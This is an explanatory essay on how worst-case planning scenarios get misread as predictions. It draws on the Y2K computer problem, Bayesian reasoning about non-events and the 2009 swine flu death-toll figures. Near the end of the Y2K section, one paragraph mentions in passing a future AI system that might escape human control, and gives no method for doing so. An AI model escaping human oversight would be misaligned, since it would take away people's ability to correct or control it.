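# Worst-case exercises read as predictions, and what happens to the planners' credibility

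## Scenarios, stress tests and forecasts

In July 2009 England's chief medical officer told the health service to plan for a worst case of 65,000 swine flu deaths across the United Kingdom, and newspapers put the number in their headlines. The United Kingdom eventually recorded fewer than 500 deaths.

Governments, central banks, health agencies and climate scientists all write descriptions of very bad futures to test whether hospitals have enough beds, whether banks would run out of capital, or whether a flood plan still works once the telephones are down. A worst-case exercise is any use of such a description to test plans, on paper, in a model or in a meeting. Planners usually do not expect the disaster to happen, but many readers take the description as a forecast. When the disaster fails to arrive, those readers may decide that the planners were incompetent or lying. Whether they are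 right depends on distinctions that everyday speech mostly ignores.

### The vocabulary

A forecast, or prediction, is a statement of what will probably happen, and the outcome can count against it. The IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, describes a climate forecast in its 2022 glossary as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, usually in probabilities. If a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain on each of a hundred days and it rains on only forty of them, the forecasts were poor. If it rains on about seventy, the forecaster is calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply.

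A projection is a calculation of what would happen under stated assumptions. In April 2026 Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) published one in which the UK population peaks at 72.5 million in 2054, assuming that net migration settles at 230,000 people a year and making further assumptions about births and deaths. The previous edition assumed net migration of 340,000, and the population kept growing until 2096. The ONS warns readers not to use the figures as a forecast, a warning that the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank, dismissed as "a distinction without difference". Its argument relied on the Latin and other roots of the two words, which say little about how statisticians use them now. The complaint still has some force, because the ONS recommends the same figures for estimating future pension costs and demand for schools, and officials who budget on them are treating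 them as roughly what will happen.

A scenario is a description of a possible future that people use for thinking or planning, whether or not that future is likely. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* adds that a scenario's assumptions should be plausible and consistent with one another. For example, a climate researcher might describe a century in which populations grow and countries keep building coal power stations. If the researcher then runs a climate model with the resulting emissions, the warming it calculates is a projection.

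A stress test checks whether an institution or system would withstand a severe scenario. For its 2026 test, the Federal Reserve (2026), the US central bank, assessed 32 large banks against a hypothetical recession in which unemployment climbs to 10 per cent and house prices fall by about 30 per cent. It reported in June that the banks could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses and still lend. The result does not show whether unemployment is heading for 10 per cent.

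In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their response to an invented emergency. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), gives the purpose as generating discussion. For example, a facilitator might tell a county's fire chief, hospital director and head of schools that a train has spilled chlorine beside a primary school. They would discuss their response without moving any ambulances, and might discover that the hospital and the schools were both counting on the same buses.

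The British government uses the term "reasonable worst case" for the most severe outcome that officials consider plausible enough to plan for. According to its *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), planners first discard the highly unlikely extremes. For a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, the reasonable worst case is that half the population falls ill, and the government puts the chance of this at 5 to 25 per cent over five years. Officials must use judgement to decide which outcomes are plausible, and philosophers have criticised the concept over its use during COVID-19.

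### Why planners choose unlikely disasters

The UK Health Security Agency published its first general assessment of health threats in June 2026. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) sets out how analysts build a worst case. They gather evidence on past outbreaks and list the forces that would shape a new one, such as public behaviour and medical technology. For each force they then pick the assumption that leads to a high-impact result, so the scenario is severe by design. In a separate step they estimate how likely that scenario is to occur at least once in five years. Problems usually start when people report the scenario's severity without its likelihood, or the reverse.

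Planners want the scenario to be unlikely because ordinary years already test ordinary plans. The Bank of England's *Stress testing the UK banking system* (2025) describes a test of British banks against a hypothetical recession in which the economy shrinks by 5 per cent, house prices fall by 28 per cent and the Bank's interest rate reaches 8 per cent. The Bank called this a "tail risk", meaning an extreme outcome that is possible but unlikely. If it had tested the banks only against the economy it expected, a pass would have shown almost nothing about how much capital they need in a crisis. The Bank also publishes economic forecasts, through a different committee, and takes care to keep the stress scenario separate from them.

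Severe scenarios also help planners prepare for disasters that the scenarios don't describe. Staff absence, power cuts and broken supply chains can have many causes, and the UK government plans for these shared consequences because it cannot predict which disaster will happen.

Paying for protection against an unlikely event can be sensible. Suppose there is a 1-in-20 chance of a £10 billion loss, and a £100 million measure would halve the loss. On average the measure saves a twentieth of £5 billion, or £250 million, so it is worth buying. But in nineteen cases out of twenty the loss won't happen, and the £100 million will look wasted.

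### Three misreadings

Reading a worst case as a forecast is the most common error and the easiest to explain. Peter Sandman, an American risk-communication consultant, argued in *Worst Case Scenarios* (2004) that most people have trouble keeping both severity and improbability in mind, because a terrible outcome calls for precautions and an unlikely one seems not to. They focus on one instead, and those who focus on severity hear "65,000 deaths" but miss "at worst". The audience matters too. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is for risk practitioners, businesses and voluntary organisations, who know to look for the likelihood score, while a newspaper reader may never see one.

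People who focus on how improbable the scenario is make the opposite mistake and treat it as too unlikely to act on. Sandman's example is a US rule that made factories work out their worst possible accident and tell the neighbours. Managers who stressed how improbable the accident was tended to face frightened residents demanding zero risk. Managers who dwelt on how many people the plant could kill tended to hear residents object that the accident was very unlikely. Sandman compares this to a seesaw on which an undecided audience takes the seat the speaker leaves empty. This is a consultant's experience rather than an experiment, so it is better evidence that both reactions occur than that anyone can produce them deliberately.

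The remaining misreading is that an exercise is evidence of a plan or of foreknowledge. Conspiracy theorists made this claim about Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in New York in October 2019, a few weeks before Covid-19 broke out. But planners rehearse the emergencies that experts expect sooner or later, so some rehearsals are bound to come shortly before a real emergency. If agencies rehearse 20 unrelated emergencies, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening in the next five years, the chance that at least one happens is 64 per cent. Britain's 2026 risk register alone lists 95. Better evidence of foreknowledge would be a detail in the exercise that nobody could have worked out from public knowledge at the time.

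### What a non-event proves

Suppose a planner puts the chance of a disaster over a given period at 1 in 20. An observer initially thinks it equally likely that the planner is calibrated or exaggerates tenfold, in which case the true chance is 1 in 200. The period ends without a disaster.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, weights each view by the probability it gave to what actually occurred. If the planner is calibrated, a quiet outcome had a 95 per cent chance. If the planner exaggerates, it had a 99.5 per cent chance. Belief in the calibrated planner becomes

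0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.995) = 0.488

or about 49 per cent. One non-event has moved the observer by a single percentage point. Even if the alternative were a planner who makes up impossible disasters, with a true chance of zero, belief would fall only to 48.7 per cent.

Belief in the planner falls slowly with repeated non-events. After ten independent non-events, the two probabilities are 0.95^10 = 0.599 and 0.995^10 = 0.951, and belief in the planner falls to about 39 per cent. It takes 48 to push it below 10 per cent. Ten warnings about the same winter are not independent, because they tend to be right or wrong together, so they count for not much more than one.

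Suppose a forecaster says an event is 90 per cent likely and a rival says 10 per cent. The observer again starts at even odds, and again the event does not happen. The forecaster had given that outcome a 10 per cent chance and the rival 90 per cent, so the observer's belief in the forecaster drops from 50 per cent to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9), or 10 per cent. Someone who mistakes a worst case for a forecast applies the same arithmetic to the planner, and lowers their belief in the planner by 40 percentage points when the evidence justifies a drop of one.

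A predicted disaster that occurs is far more informative about the planner than one that does not. If the 1-in-20 disaster strikes, belief that the planner is calibrated rises from 50 to 91 per cent, because the disasters an exaggerator warns of hardly ever happen.

Planners can still be checked, but an auditor has to pool many scenarios. If a calibrated planner rates a hundred unrelated risks at 1 in 20, about five should happen. If none did, an auditor who had thought the planner equally likely to be calibrated or exaggerating tenfold should cut the chance of calibration from 50 per cent to 1. The audit is possible only if the planner published likelihoods, because without them no outcome can count for or against a scenario. Britain's register sorts risks into five bands. A risk of 1 in 200 falls in the band from 0.2 to 1 per cent, and a risk of 1 in 20 sits on the border between the two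 bands above it, so a tenfold exaggeration would shift a risk by one or two columns on the chart.

### The preparedness paradox, and credibility

The calculation so far assumes that the warning did not change the danger, but warnings are often meant to reduce it. Successful preparation removes the harm that would have shown it was needed, which is known as the preparedness paradox. If the preparations were certain to prevent the disaster, a quiet outcome had a probability of 100 per cent whether the planner was calibrated or exaggerating, so the observer's belief that the planner was calibrated should stay at 50 per cent.

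When a disaster that people prepared for doesn't happen, only other evidence can show whether they averted it or it was never coming. That evidence might be the faults that engineers found and repaired, or the fate of places that faced the same threat and did less about it, a comparison people drew after the year 2000 computer problem. Without such evidence, people who exaggerated the threat can claim credit for everything that didn't go wrong.

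In some fields more than others, preparation can explain why a worst case did not happen. Vaccination can stop an outbreak from spreading, but extra bank capital only limits the damage from a trade war or an oil shock and does not prevent either. If the recession in a stress scenario never arrives, the banks' preparations are very unlikely to be the reason.

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source is competent and honest, and acts on what it says. These can vary separately. A householder may think the flood agency is sincere but poor at judging rivers, or skilled but inclined to inflate its numbers at budget time. Another may trust the agency on both counts and still refuse to leave the house at three in the morning. By the arithmetic above, one quiet season is weak evidence about competence and even weaker evidence about honesty, which people can judge better from what the agency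 disclosed beforehand and what it said once the threat had passed.

Sandman argues that candour protects credibility, and that concealing the worst case does more harm than disclosing it if people already suspect it or are likely to find out. Sandman cites research by the National Institute for Chemical Studies, which found that telling factory neighbours about emergency plans calmed them and lowered their estimates of how likely an accident was. That research concerns fear before an event, so the effect of repeated false alarms on trust afterwards needs separate study.

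### Schneier and Clarke on imagining the worst

Some critics object to thinking in worst cases, however carefully planners label them. In May 2010, after a conference panel swapped nightmare scenarios about attacks on power grids and banks, the security technologist Bruce Schneier replied that the real nightmare was people who keep talking about nightmare scenarios. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, Schneier argued that such thinking means imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain, substituting imagination for risk analysis.

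Schneier makes four arguments against worst-case thinking. People who reason this way do only half of a cost-benefit analysis, because they count what might go wrong and neglect what the precaution costs and what the activity is worth. They get the burden of proof wrong by demanding proof that the worst case is impossible, which nobody can give. Their method can support any conclusion, since a nuclear power station might melt down, but without it the country might run short of electricity and slide into anarchy. The method also works better the less people know about a threat, because ignorance leaves them more room to imagine. Schneier says the practical results include absurd airport security and, at the extreme, hasty and dangerous action against threats that may not exist.

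Schneier criticises people who treat the worst case as certain. An official who writes "half the population ill, 5 to 25 per cent over five years" avoids this error by giving a likelihood, but a reader who ignores the likelihood is treating the worst case as certain. The argument therefore describes well how a worst case changes when it becomes a headline.

In *Worst Cases*, the sociologist Lee Clarke (2005) defended the practice as possibilistic thinking, which puts consequences ahead of probabilities, and argued that modern societies had come to regard probability as the only rational guide. *An Interview with Lee Clarke*, published with the book, gives everyday examples. Airline passengers know that a crash is extremely unlikely, but they also know what happens if the aircraft gets into serious trouble at thirty thousand feet, and it is reasonable to keep both in mind. Nobody calls people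 irrational for buying life insurance, though they will probably not die this year. Clarke also cites New Orleans, where officials behaved as if the flood had been unimaginable, even though the book had outlined one before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005 and engineers knew how to prevent it.

Clarke and Schneier disagree less than their slogans suggest. Clarke wants possibilities to balance probabilities but accepts that probabilistic thinking is necessary, while Schneier objects to letting possibilities take over. They disagree about events whose probability nobody can estimate. Life insurance does not help Clarke's case much there, because insurers set premiums from known death rates, and no such table exists for an event without precedent. Schneier's advice to calculate the odds then gives a planner little to work with, while Clarke's gives no rule for when to stop, since any sufficiently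 vivid catastrophe could be used to justify a budget. The IPCC takes a middle course. It considers outcomes whose probability is low "or not well known" if the consequences would be very large, and adds that these outcomes are not necessarily the most likely.

Kevin Quigley, a Canadian scholar of public administration, tested Clarke's approach against a real case. *Planning for the Worst, Bringing Out the Best* (Quigley, 2008) examined how the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and Federal Aviation Administration prepared for the year 2000, when computers that stored years as two digits might have failed. Thorough worst-case planning could reveal how complicated systems depended on one another, as Clarke would hope. It could also lead planners to dismiss reasonable efforts to moderate the response, and it left out what else the money and effort might have achieved, the half of the calculation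 that Schneier said would be missing.

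## The year 2000 computer problem

Quigley's two agencies were preparing for the millennium bug, or Y2K, which became the best-known modern example of a predicted disaster that did not happen. By rough estimates, governments and companies worldwide spent $300 billion to $500 billion on it. On 1 January 2000 the power stayed on and aircraft kept flying, and people have argued ever since about whether the spending was the reason.

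### The fault

Programmers in the 1960s wrote years with two digits because storage was expensive and much of their data was stored on 80-column punched cards. They expected their programs to be replaced long before 2000, but many were not.

A two-digit year causes trouble when a calculation crosses the century. A program finds a person's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a child born in 1995, the answer in 1999 was

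99 − 95 = 4

and in 2000 it was

00 − 95 = −95

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits could calculate the age of a child born in 1995 as −95, or as 95 if it dropped the minus sign. Payroll software at the German Opera in Berlin did take small children for 95-year-olds, and some employees lost their family subsidy. The lecture *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) collects this case and dozens like it. Martyn Thomas, a British software engineer, had led Deloitte's international consulting on the problem, so he was both an expert and an interested party.

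Sorting also went wrong, because 00 comes before 99. An automated radio station in New Zealand kept playing the 11 pm news from New Year's Eve because its computer treated it as the latest bulletin. Expiry dates caused failures years before 2000. In 1996 a computer rejected a batch of tinned corned beef with a use-by date of 00 because it calculated that the batch was 96 years out of date, according to the UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000).

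The thorough repair was to store four-digit years in a system and in every other system that exchanged data with it. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and added a rule, for example that 00 to 19 meant 2000 to 2019 and 20 to 99 meant 1920 to 1999. This worked until dates passed the end of the window. It also caused new errors when two linked programs used different windows, since one might read "20" as 2020 and the other as 1920.

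Companies usually deal with software errors one at a time, but this one could hit thousands of systems on the same night. Engineers also worried about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory controls, which were hard to find and often impossible to repair without replacing the equipment.

### Demonstrations, plans and predictions of collapse

Engineers could show that the fault was real by turning a clock forward. Chrysler did this at a Michigan car plant in mid-1997, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility tried it in mid-1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. Predicting how far such failures would spread was much harder. In March 1999, MIT Technology Review's *Why 2K?* predicted "a few pretty bad situations" but no catastrophe, and added that nobody really knew.

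Officials planned for disruption without claiming to know how large it would be. FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report* (1999) records that Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that it might be a bump in the road or might set off a worldwide recession. In Britain the government hired consultants to map 58 processes that kept the country running and how they depended on each other. It aimed for "no material disruption" to essential services, and appointed bodies to assess 25 sectors independently. By the end of November 1999 all 25 had the top rating. That month the National Audit Office's *The Millennium Threat* (1999) advised that little more could be done to repair systems, and that the remaining work was on continuity plans for whatever still failed.

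Some organisations did make forecasts. According to the Archives of IT, the research firm Forrester predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems. On 8 November 1999 Taskforce 2000, a British industry body, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. The American and Australian governments announced plans to withdraw non-essential embassy staff from countries they considered unprepared.

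Predictions of total collapse came mostly from outside government. Believers used the acronym TEOTWAWKI, for "the end of the world as we know it", and some moved to the country with stores of food. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer, hoped that a simpler society would follow. The columnist Larry Seltzer's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (eWeek, 2005) describes the software author Ed Yourdon's argument that if each system has some chance of failing and all are connected, widespread failure becomes almost inevitable. The arithmetic is sound, since a company with twenty suppliers, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of failing, has an 88 per cent chance that at least one will fail. But one failed supplier stops the company only if the company has no stock, no substitute and no way to order by telephone.

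Readers could easily move from claims about gaps in plans to predictions of what would happen. In its February 1999 report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, Bennett's committee, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, complained that national emergency planning was only beginning and that FEMA's contingency plans were still drafts. The day after the committee released the report, Webster, who had written a Y2K survival guide, published a commentary on it, *Darker Than You Think* (1999).

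John Koskinen, who ran the White House's Y2K council, himself blurred the line between a worst case and a prediction. Shortly after the rollover, he said it had been clear two years earlier that the world as we knew it would end if nobody did more than they already had. That projection depended on a condition that never held, so the quiet new year could neither refute nor confirm it.

### Costs and failures

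*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the final report of Bennett's Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cited a Commerce Department estimate that the United States spent about $100 billion, including more than $8 billion by the federal government. The consultancy Gartner estimated American spending at $150 billion to $225 billion, while International Data Corporation (IDC) estimated it at $134 billion, out of $320 billion worldwide. The often-quoted world total of $500 billion came from a *Newsweek* journalist. British central government spent about £380 million, the health service in England £350 million and local councils in England and Wales an estimated £200 million. With £58 million for Action 2000, the company that ran the public campaign, the total was nearly £1 billion, excluding spending by private firms.

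Hundreds of systems failed on or after 1 January, and most of the failures were trivial. Eight hundred slot machines shut down in Delaware. A video shop in New York State billed a customer $91,250 for a film rented for a hundred years. Courthouse systems in Naples and Venice failed, and the central court in Bari lost its 1999 data. The Senate committee compiled its list from news services and other sources it thought reliable, but it could not check each incident or confirm that the date had caused it. Thomas's list includes fifteen nuclear reactor shutdowns, taken from a news page that has since disappeared. The claim needs better evidence, because the committee recorded only minor faults at American nuclear plants and, at worst, a 45 per cent cut in generation in Ukraine.

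The most serious case involved a pathology system used in nine British hospitals. From January 2000 it miscalculated mothers' dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong Down's syndrome test results. Women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests. The error was discovered after a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The system had worked properly for the previous ten years.

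Repairs also caused damage. A faulty fix at the Pentagon stopped it processing any satellite intelligence for two and a half hours, and only a small amount came through for several days afterwards. An Australian utility that had hurriedly replaced its software could no longer issue accurate bills, ran out of money and had to be rescued by the state government.

Nobody knows the full number of failures, because companies and governments had no reason to publicise them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the international centre that collected them, although reliable news services had reported many there. The Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Bennett told the Senate people abroad had been embarrassed to admit their problems.

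### The official verdicts

The Senate committee concluded that the effort was justified and the spending necessary, based on what it knew in 1998 and early 1999, when testimony persuaded it that doing less would be too dangerous. That is a fair way to judge a precaution, but it doesn't show how much the precaution achieved. The committee had expected a quiet new year in the United States but was surprised by the quiet abroad.

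The British review was more definite, reporting that the objective had been "fully achieved" and that the work and spending had been worthwhile. Margaret Beckett, the minister who had overseen the programme, published the review and told the Commons in November 2000 that Britain's escape "did not happen by accident" (Hansard, 2000). In both countries, the reviewers had spent two years urging people to prepare.

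The Australian economist John Quiggin made the main case against them in *The Y2K scare* (2005). He wrote that no government had seriously compared the costs with the benefits, and that Australia had accounted for an estimated A$12 billion of spending in a 17-page report. He argued that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. In his view, organisations should have repaired in advance only the few systems that had to run continuously, and mended the others if they broke, an approach known as "fix on failure".

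### Repair or exaggeration

The case for repair rests on the faults that engineers found. The British defence ministry discovered that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. About one in ten Visa card terminals could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Someone would have had to deal with these faults, but a list of repairs doesn't show how much harm the faults would have done, or whether fixing them in January 2000 would have been good enough.

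The evidence suggests that the risk from embedded chips was exaggerated. In late 1998 and early 1999 experts projected that 2 to 3 per cent would fail. By the last quarter of 1999 tests suggested a rate of 0.001 per cent, at least two thousand times lower. Repairs can hardly explain the drop, since engineers could seldom repair these chips. The most frightening predictions, of failing lifts and power stations, had depended on the chips failing.

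Quiggin also argued that evidence about the likely failures was available before 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting systems already had to handle the new dates. Gartner had estimated that 35 per cent of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Reportedly, no critical system failed in 1999, so the best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

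This argument is good but has two weaknesses. First, financial years test accounting software but provide little evidence about a machine whose clock misbehaves at midnight, and Gartner's own chart showed a separate spike for embedded systems at the rollover. Second, Quiggin's evidence appeared in 1999, when most of the money had already been spent. By IDC's figures, the United States spent $34 billion that year out of a total of $134 billion.

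### Prepared and unprepared places

Looking at places that did little to prepare avoids the preparedness paradox. Quiggin's main example is Italy, where the official Y2K committee first met in February 1999 and the committee's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the bug was. Many small firms and schools in English-speaking countries had also done little. In Britain, about one small or medium-sized firm in seven was still not on course to be ready in October 1999. None of these groups suffered noticeably more than those that had prepared well.

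An invented example shows why this matters more than the quiet in London or New York. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the danger was serious and that it was exaggerated. In a well-repaired country a quiet new year teaches almost nothing. In an unrepaired country the serious view might give quiet a 10 per cent chance and the other view 95 per cent. Belief that the danger was serious would then fall from 50 per cent to

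0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.95) = 0.095

or about 10 per cent. But suppose there is an even chance that the country had quietly done enough repairs to be safe. The serious view now gives a quiet outcome a chance of 52.5 per cent, and belief falls only to 36 per cent. The test is therefore only as good as the evidence that the unprepared were really unprepared.

For Italy that evidence is mixed. IDC estimated that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999 alone. An international coordination centre set up under the United Nations divided each country's spending by its number of telephone lines, a crude measure of how computerised it was. This gave about $195 a line in the United States, $97 in Italy and $38 in Venezuela. By this measure Italy spent half as much as the United States, which was still a substantial amount. It had also concentrated on its critical systems, roughly the policy that Quiggin recommended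 for everyone.

Latecomers benefited from other people's work, too. Suppliers corrected their software once for all their customers. Repairs cost $1 or $2 per line of code in 1996, but automated tools eventually cut that to a few cents, so countries that started late could catch up cheaply. The Senate committee thought it had underestimated how much repair work went on in the last two months of 1999, and how far multinational companies had pushed their host countries to prepare. Quiggin replies that if free-riding worked so well, Australia should have tried it. That is a reasonable point about Australia, but someone had to pay to develop the tools before latecomers could use them.

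The committee's defenders also say that less computerised countries faced less risk. Quiggin accepts this for very poor countries but calls it absurd for Italy. If the standard account of the bug was right, moderately rich countries running mainframes from the 1970s should have fared worst.

The comparison is strongest for small organisations. In its final report, Koskinen's council tried to explain why small businesses had so few problems. It cited surveys in which over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K failures before the rollover and had fixed them without the public noticing. Quiggin took this as an admission that fix on failure had worked, and for ordinary small firms his reading is hard to dispute.

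The evidence cannot show what would have happened if the large banks, telephone companies and tax offices had done nothing, because nearly all of them made repairs, leaving no unrepaired group for comparison. Nor can it show that the last half of the American spending was wasted. At Italy's rate per telephone line, the United States would have spent about $17 billion less in 1999, but American systems were more interconnected, and part of the difference paid for the tools that Italy used.

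### What the programmers replied

Quiggin, signing as John Q (2006), restated the argument in *The misallocation of scepticism* on the blog Crooked Timber, and programmers and managers replied in the comments. One said that a general scientific assessment was impossible because each company had to audit its own code. Another argued that bugs cost far more to fix after they strike, and that if many systems failed at once there might not have been enough programmers to repair them. That possible shortage is the best objection to fix on failure, which works for one broken payroll system but might not work for ten thousand in the same week.

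Other comments supported Quiggin. Nathan Williams, who had worked for a firm auditing Y2K code, saw about 10,000 date-handling errors in eight months and concluded that they were "just noise" compared with the usual level of bugs. A member of an online group of Y2K professionals remembered a poll on a scale from 1, meaning the lights stay on, to 5, meaning the end of civilisation. The average was between 3 and 4, where 3 meant a lot of overtime and not much broken. The same commenter had no idea how the world had got through so cleanly. These are recollections by people who chose to comment, but they suggest that the specialists had overestimated the danger along with everyone else.

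Much of the remaining disagreement comes from people having different organisations in mind. Quiggin returned to the subject 25 years after the event in *Y2K*, which drew a reply from an engineer who had found faults in Queensland laboratory software that would have affected pathology services for millions of patients. Samples perish, so a stopped laboratory builds up a backlog it can't easily clear. Quiggin agreed that the repairs in such places were a success, but objected to a government office checking whether its microwave ovens were compliant.

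Quigley's study falls between these positions. It drew on official documents, interviews and media coverage of the two agencies. These sources are good evidence of how planners reasoned, but they don't measure how many failures the planners prevented. The Federal Aviation Administration did have failures on the night, when its wind-shear warning systems displayed error messages at several airports, including Denver and Atlanta. Technicians restarted the computers, and the last was working normally in just over two hours. So even an agency that had planned exhaustively relied on fix on failure for the problems it missed, and its plan included having staff on duty that night.

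Quiggin explained the overspending as a way for managers to avoid blame. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little if nothing broke, and might lose a career or a lawsuit if something did. A manager who repaired everything was safe, because an uneventful New Year would look like success and nobody sued over wasted money.

### Hoax, near miss and byword

By 6 January 2000, Rankin (2000) was already using his New Zealand column, *Rankin On Thursday*, to answer people who claimed that computer consultants had invented the bug. Five years later Seltzer wrote in eWeek that there must have been "an awful lot of lying", mostly for consulting fees, though he accepted that many experienced people with nothing to gain had believed in the danger. Thomas confirms that some suppliers refused to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, so that customers would have to buy new models.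 But the dishonest sellers were exploiting a fault that engineers could demonstrate, so the episode as a whole was not a hoax.

Thomas himself calls the year 2000 problem a near miss. The economist Arthur (2000), in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, made the same point with a fable about a German town that hired rat preventers before the year 1000. When the year came and no rats appeared, the town's leaders complained about the bill.

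Since then people have used Y2K as shorthand for both morals. Thomas objects that people cite it to dismiss expert warnings in general, including those about climate change. Quiggin thinks the Y2K money was mostly wasted but rejects that use just as firmly. Quiggin's *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009) points out that officials made the big decisions about Y2K on anecdotes and consultants' reports, with no serious scientific study behind them. Climate scientists, by contrast, have decades of published research.

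Y2K is also a poor guide to warnings about artificial intelligence. Its cause was known, its date was fixed, and an engineer could rehearse the failure by changing a clock. Nobody can do that for a future AI system that might escape human control. The uneventful start of 2000 is therefore weak evidence either that such a warning is a false alarm or that spending money in time would be enough.

Some people lost credibility without deserving to. Forrester's forecast and the warning against travelling to Italy were specific and wrong, so it was reasonable to think less of the people who made them. The British planners had promised to prevent material disruption and had given no probability of collapse, so the quiet night was not evidence against them. Casual observers seldom made that distinction. In the History Fix podcast episode *Y2K with Peter de Jager*, the host recalled running into the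 street with friends at midnight, aged eleven, seeing nothing happen, and deciding that same day that Y2K had never been real.

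## Death tolls for swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014

The planners' figures for the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 are easier to judge than those for the millennium bug, because both outbreaks happened. Each time, officials published a very large number, and within months there was a real count to compare it with.

### Six figures and one headline

Laboratories confirmed Britain's first two cases of swine flu, a new strain of influenza called H1N1, on 27 April 2009. By mid-July about 30 people had died of it. On 16 July Sir Liam Donaldson, England's chief medical officer, briefed reporters on the government's planning assumptions, the figures that hospitals and other services were supposed to prepare for.

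Each death toll was the product of three numbers. They were the UK population of about 62 million, the clinical attack rate (the share of people who fall ill) and the case fatality rate (the share of those who fall ill and then die). The lowest toll was

62,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 3,100

and the highest was

62,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.0035 = 65,100

The BBC's medical correspondent, Walsh (2009), in *Time for concern, not panic*, listed all six results that evening:

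| Share of population falling ill | If 0.1% of the ill die | If 0.35% of the ill die |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,100 | 11,000 |
| 10% | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| 30% | 19,000 | 65,000 |

Walsh told readers that these were not predictions, but expected headline writers to pick 65,000 and most people to remember it. Walsh thought the figure looked extraordinarily high given what was happening around the world.

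The headlines came out as Walsh expected. Dame Deirdre Hine, a former chief medical officer for Wales, led the independent review of the UK's response. In *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic*, Hine (2010) found that Donaldson had taken great care to explain that the numbers were for planning, and that some journalists had reported them responsibly. Even so, the impression spread that the government was "predicting" 65,000 deaths. The Chief Medical Officer's Statistical Legacy Group (2010), a panel of statisticians, scientists and officials who reviewed the pandemic data, agreed that people had often misread the assumptions as predictions despite repeated warnings.

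Donaldson had not offered the headline figure as a forecast, but it was 142 times the 457 deaths the UK had recorded by 18 March 2010. The lowest figure in the table, 3,100, was also nearly seven times the recorded toll, so anyone who took the six figures as the range of plausible outcomes had a fair complaint.

The recorded toll was probably too low, though not by enough to close the gap. Doctors seldom record flu as a cause of death, so statisticians estimate the toll of an ordinary flu season by counting how many more people than expected die while flu is circulating. Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths* explains that the often-quoted figure of 12,000 deaths a year came from this method and should not be compared with the 457 individually identified deaths. However, total deaths in England and Wales did not rise noticeably during either wave of swine flu, so a hidden toll in the tens of thousands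 is unlikely.

The main difficulty was estimating the fatality rate. If doctors know of 10,000 cases and 30 of those patients die, the rate appears to be 0.3 per cent. If another 90,000 people were ill at home and recovered without seeing a doctor, the true rate is 0.03 per cent. Hine reports that modellers had no reliable count of cases in the summer of 2009, because the illness was often too mild to notice. Many people also unexpectedly turned out to be immune already. Donaldson and colleagues later estimated in the BMJ that about 0.026 per cent of those who fell ill in England had died, roughly a quarter of the lowest rate in the July table.

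After the first wave the modellers had enough data to forecast the second, and according to Hine they did so very accurately. Officials never used those forecasts in public because they were still presenting the planning assumptions, which the public took for forecasts.

### A worst case made of worst cases

The July figure was far lower than the government's earlier planning assumption. Before 2009 the government had planned for up to half the population falling ill and 2.5 per cent of them dying, as in the 1918 pandemic. That gives 750,000 deaths, more than eleven times the 65,000 in the headlines. Emergency planners who knew the old assumption could see the new figure as a sign that the outlook had improved. Most newspaper readers had no earlier number in mind, and many people had been expecting a disaster since the first warnings about bird flu.

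Several people told Hine that the worst case was hardly reasonable, because the planners had taken a pessimistic value for each quantity and then multiplied them. Suppose a planner picks an attack rate and a fatality rate that only one pandemic in twenty would exceed in each case. If the two are unrelated, only one pandemic in 400 would exceed both. A death toll as high as the planner's is somewhat more likely than that, since a pandemic could also reach it with fewer cases and a still higher fatality rate. But it is much less likely than either assumption on its own, and the planners gave no probability for it.

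The government's pandemic modelling committee (SPI-M) discussed the problem at a special meeting on 4 March 2011. SPI-M (2011) accepted that the multiplication produced a fairly improbable scenario, but doubted that a more sophisticated calculation would lower the number enough to change plans. It also would not rule out a pandemic worse than the reasonable worst case.

The committee's more radical conclusion was that planners did not need the reasonable worst case to prepare for a pandemic. Credible pandemics well short of it would stop the health service from working normally, so a plan for the extreme gave hospitals little guidance on when to change how they worked. SPI-M preferred to estimate probabilities for a range of pandemics, including some beyond the worst case, and to weigh the cost of each precaution against them. A hospital would then plan in stages. As demand grew, it might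 cancel routine operations, then reorganise its wards, and finally admit only some of the sick while family doctors looked after the rest at home.

Members of Parliament raised a different doubt about the number's source. Bird flu had killed a far higher share of the people known to have caught it than the 1918 virus had, but the health service could not plan for anything like that. Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, said the planners had used the 1918 rate instead. Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011) records Miller's worry that they had based the worst case on what the country could spend on planning rather than on the evidence.

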